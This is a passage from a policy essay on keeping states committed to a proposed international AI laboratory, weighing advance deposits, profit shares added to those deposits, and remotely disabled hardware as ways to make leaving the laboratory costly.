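The objection is probably right about a government that is sure it can win, but few governments would be sure. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, and whether the United States is on course to get one. A member considering leaving would have the same doubts. Many such members would also have ordinary reasons to leave, such as a tight budget or a quarrel over contracts, and losing a deposit of several billion dollars could outweigh those reasons.

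Paying in advance also helps with what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, the risk that a state's intentions change after it makes a promise. A new government can repudiate its predecessor's promise with few consequences, but it cannot easily recover a deposit from a custodian that takes orders only from a tribunal. The World Bank's Ukraine fund gave similar protection when it committed most of the American contribution before Trump took office.

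The deposit could also grow with the value of AI. Under Forethought's proposal, the laboratory would pay members a share of its profits. If it instead added each member's share to that member's deposit for the first several years, the balance would rise as the laboratory's models became more valuable, without new payments from a treasury. The United Nations' levy on Iraq's oil worked similarly. A laboratory that made no profit would add nothing, and members might resent waiting for their returns.

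Hardware would be a better deposit than money against a determined state. If a member's chips were in another country and stopped working when the member left the laboratory, it would lose part of its ability to build a rival model, and that loss would still matter as AI improved. Kill switches and a divided model, as in Forethought's plan, would have a similar effect. But someone would still have to decide when to use them. A host government that would hesitate to take $10 billion might also be much more tempted to seize a data center full of advanced chips.
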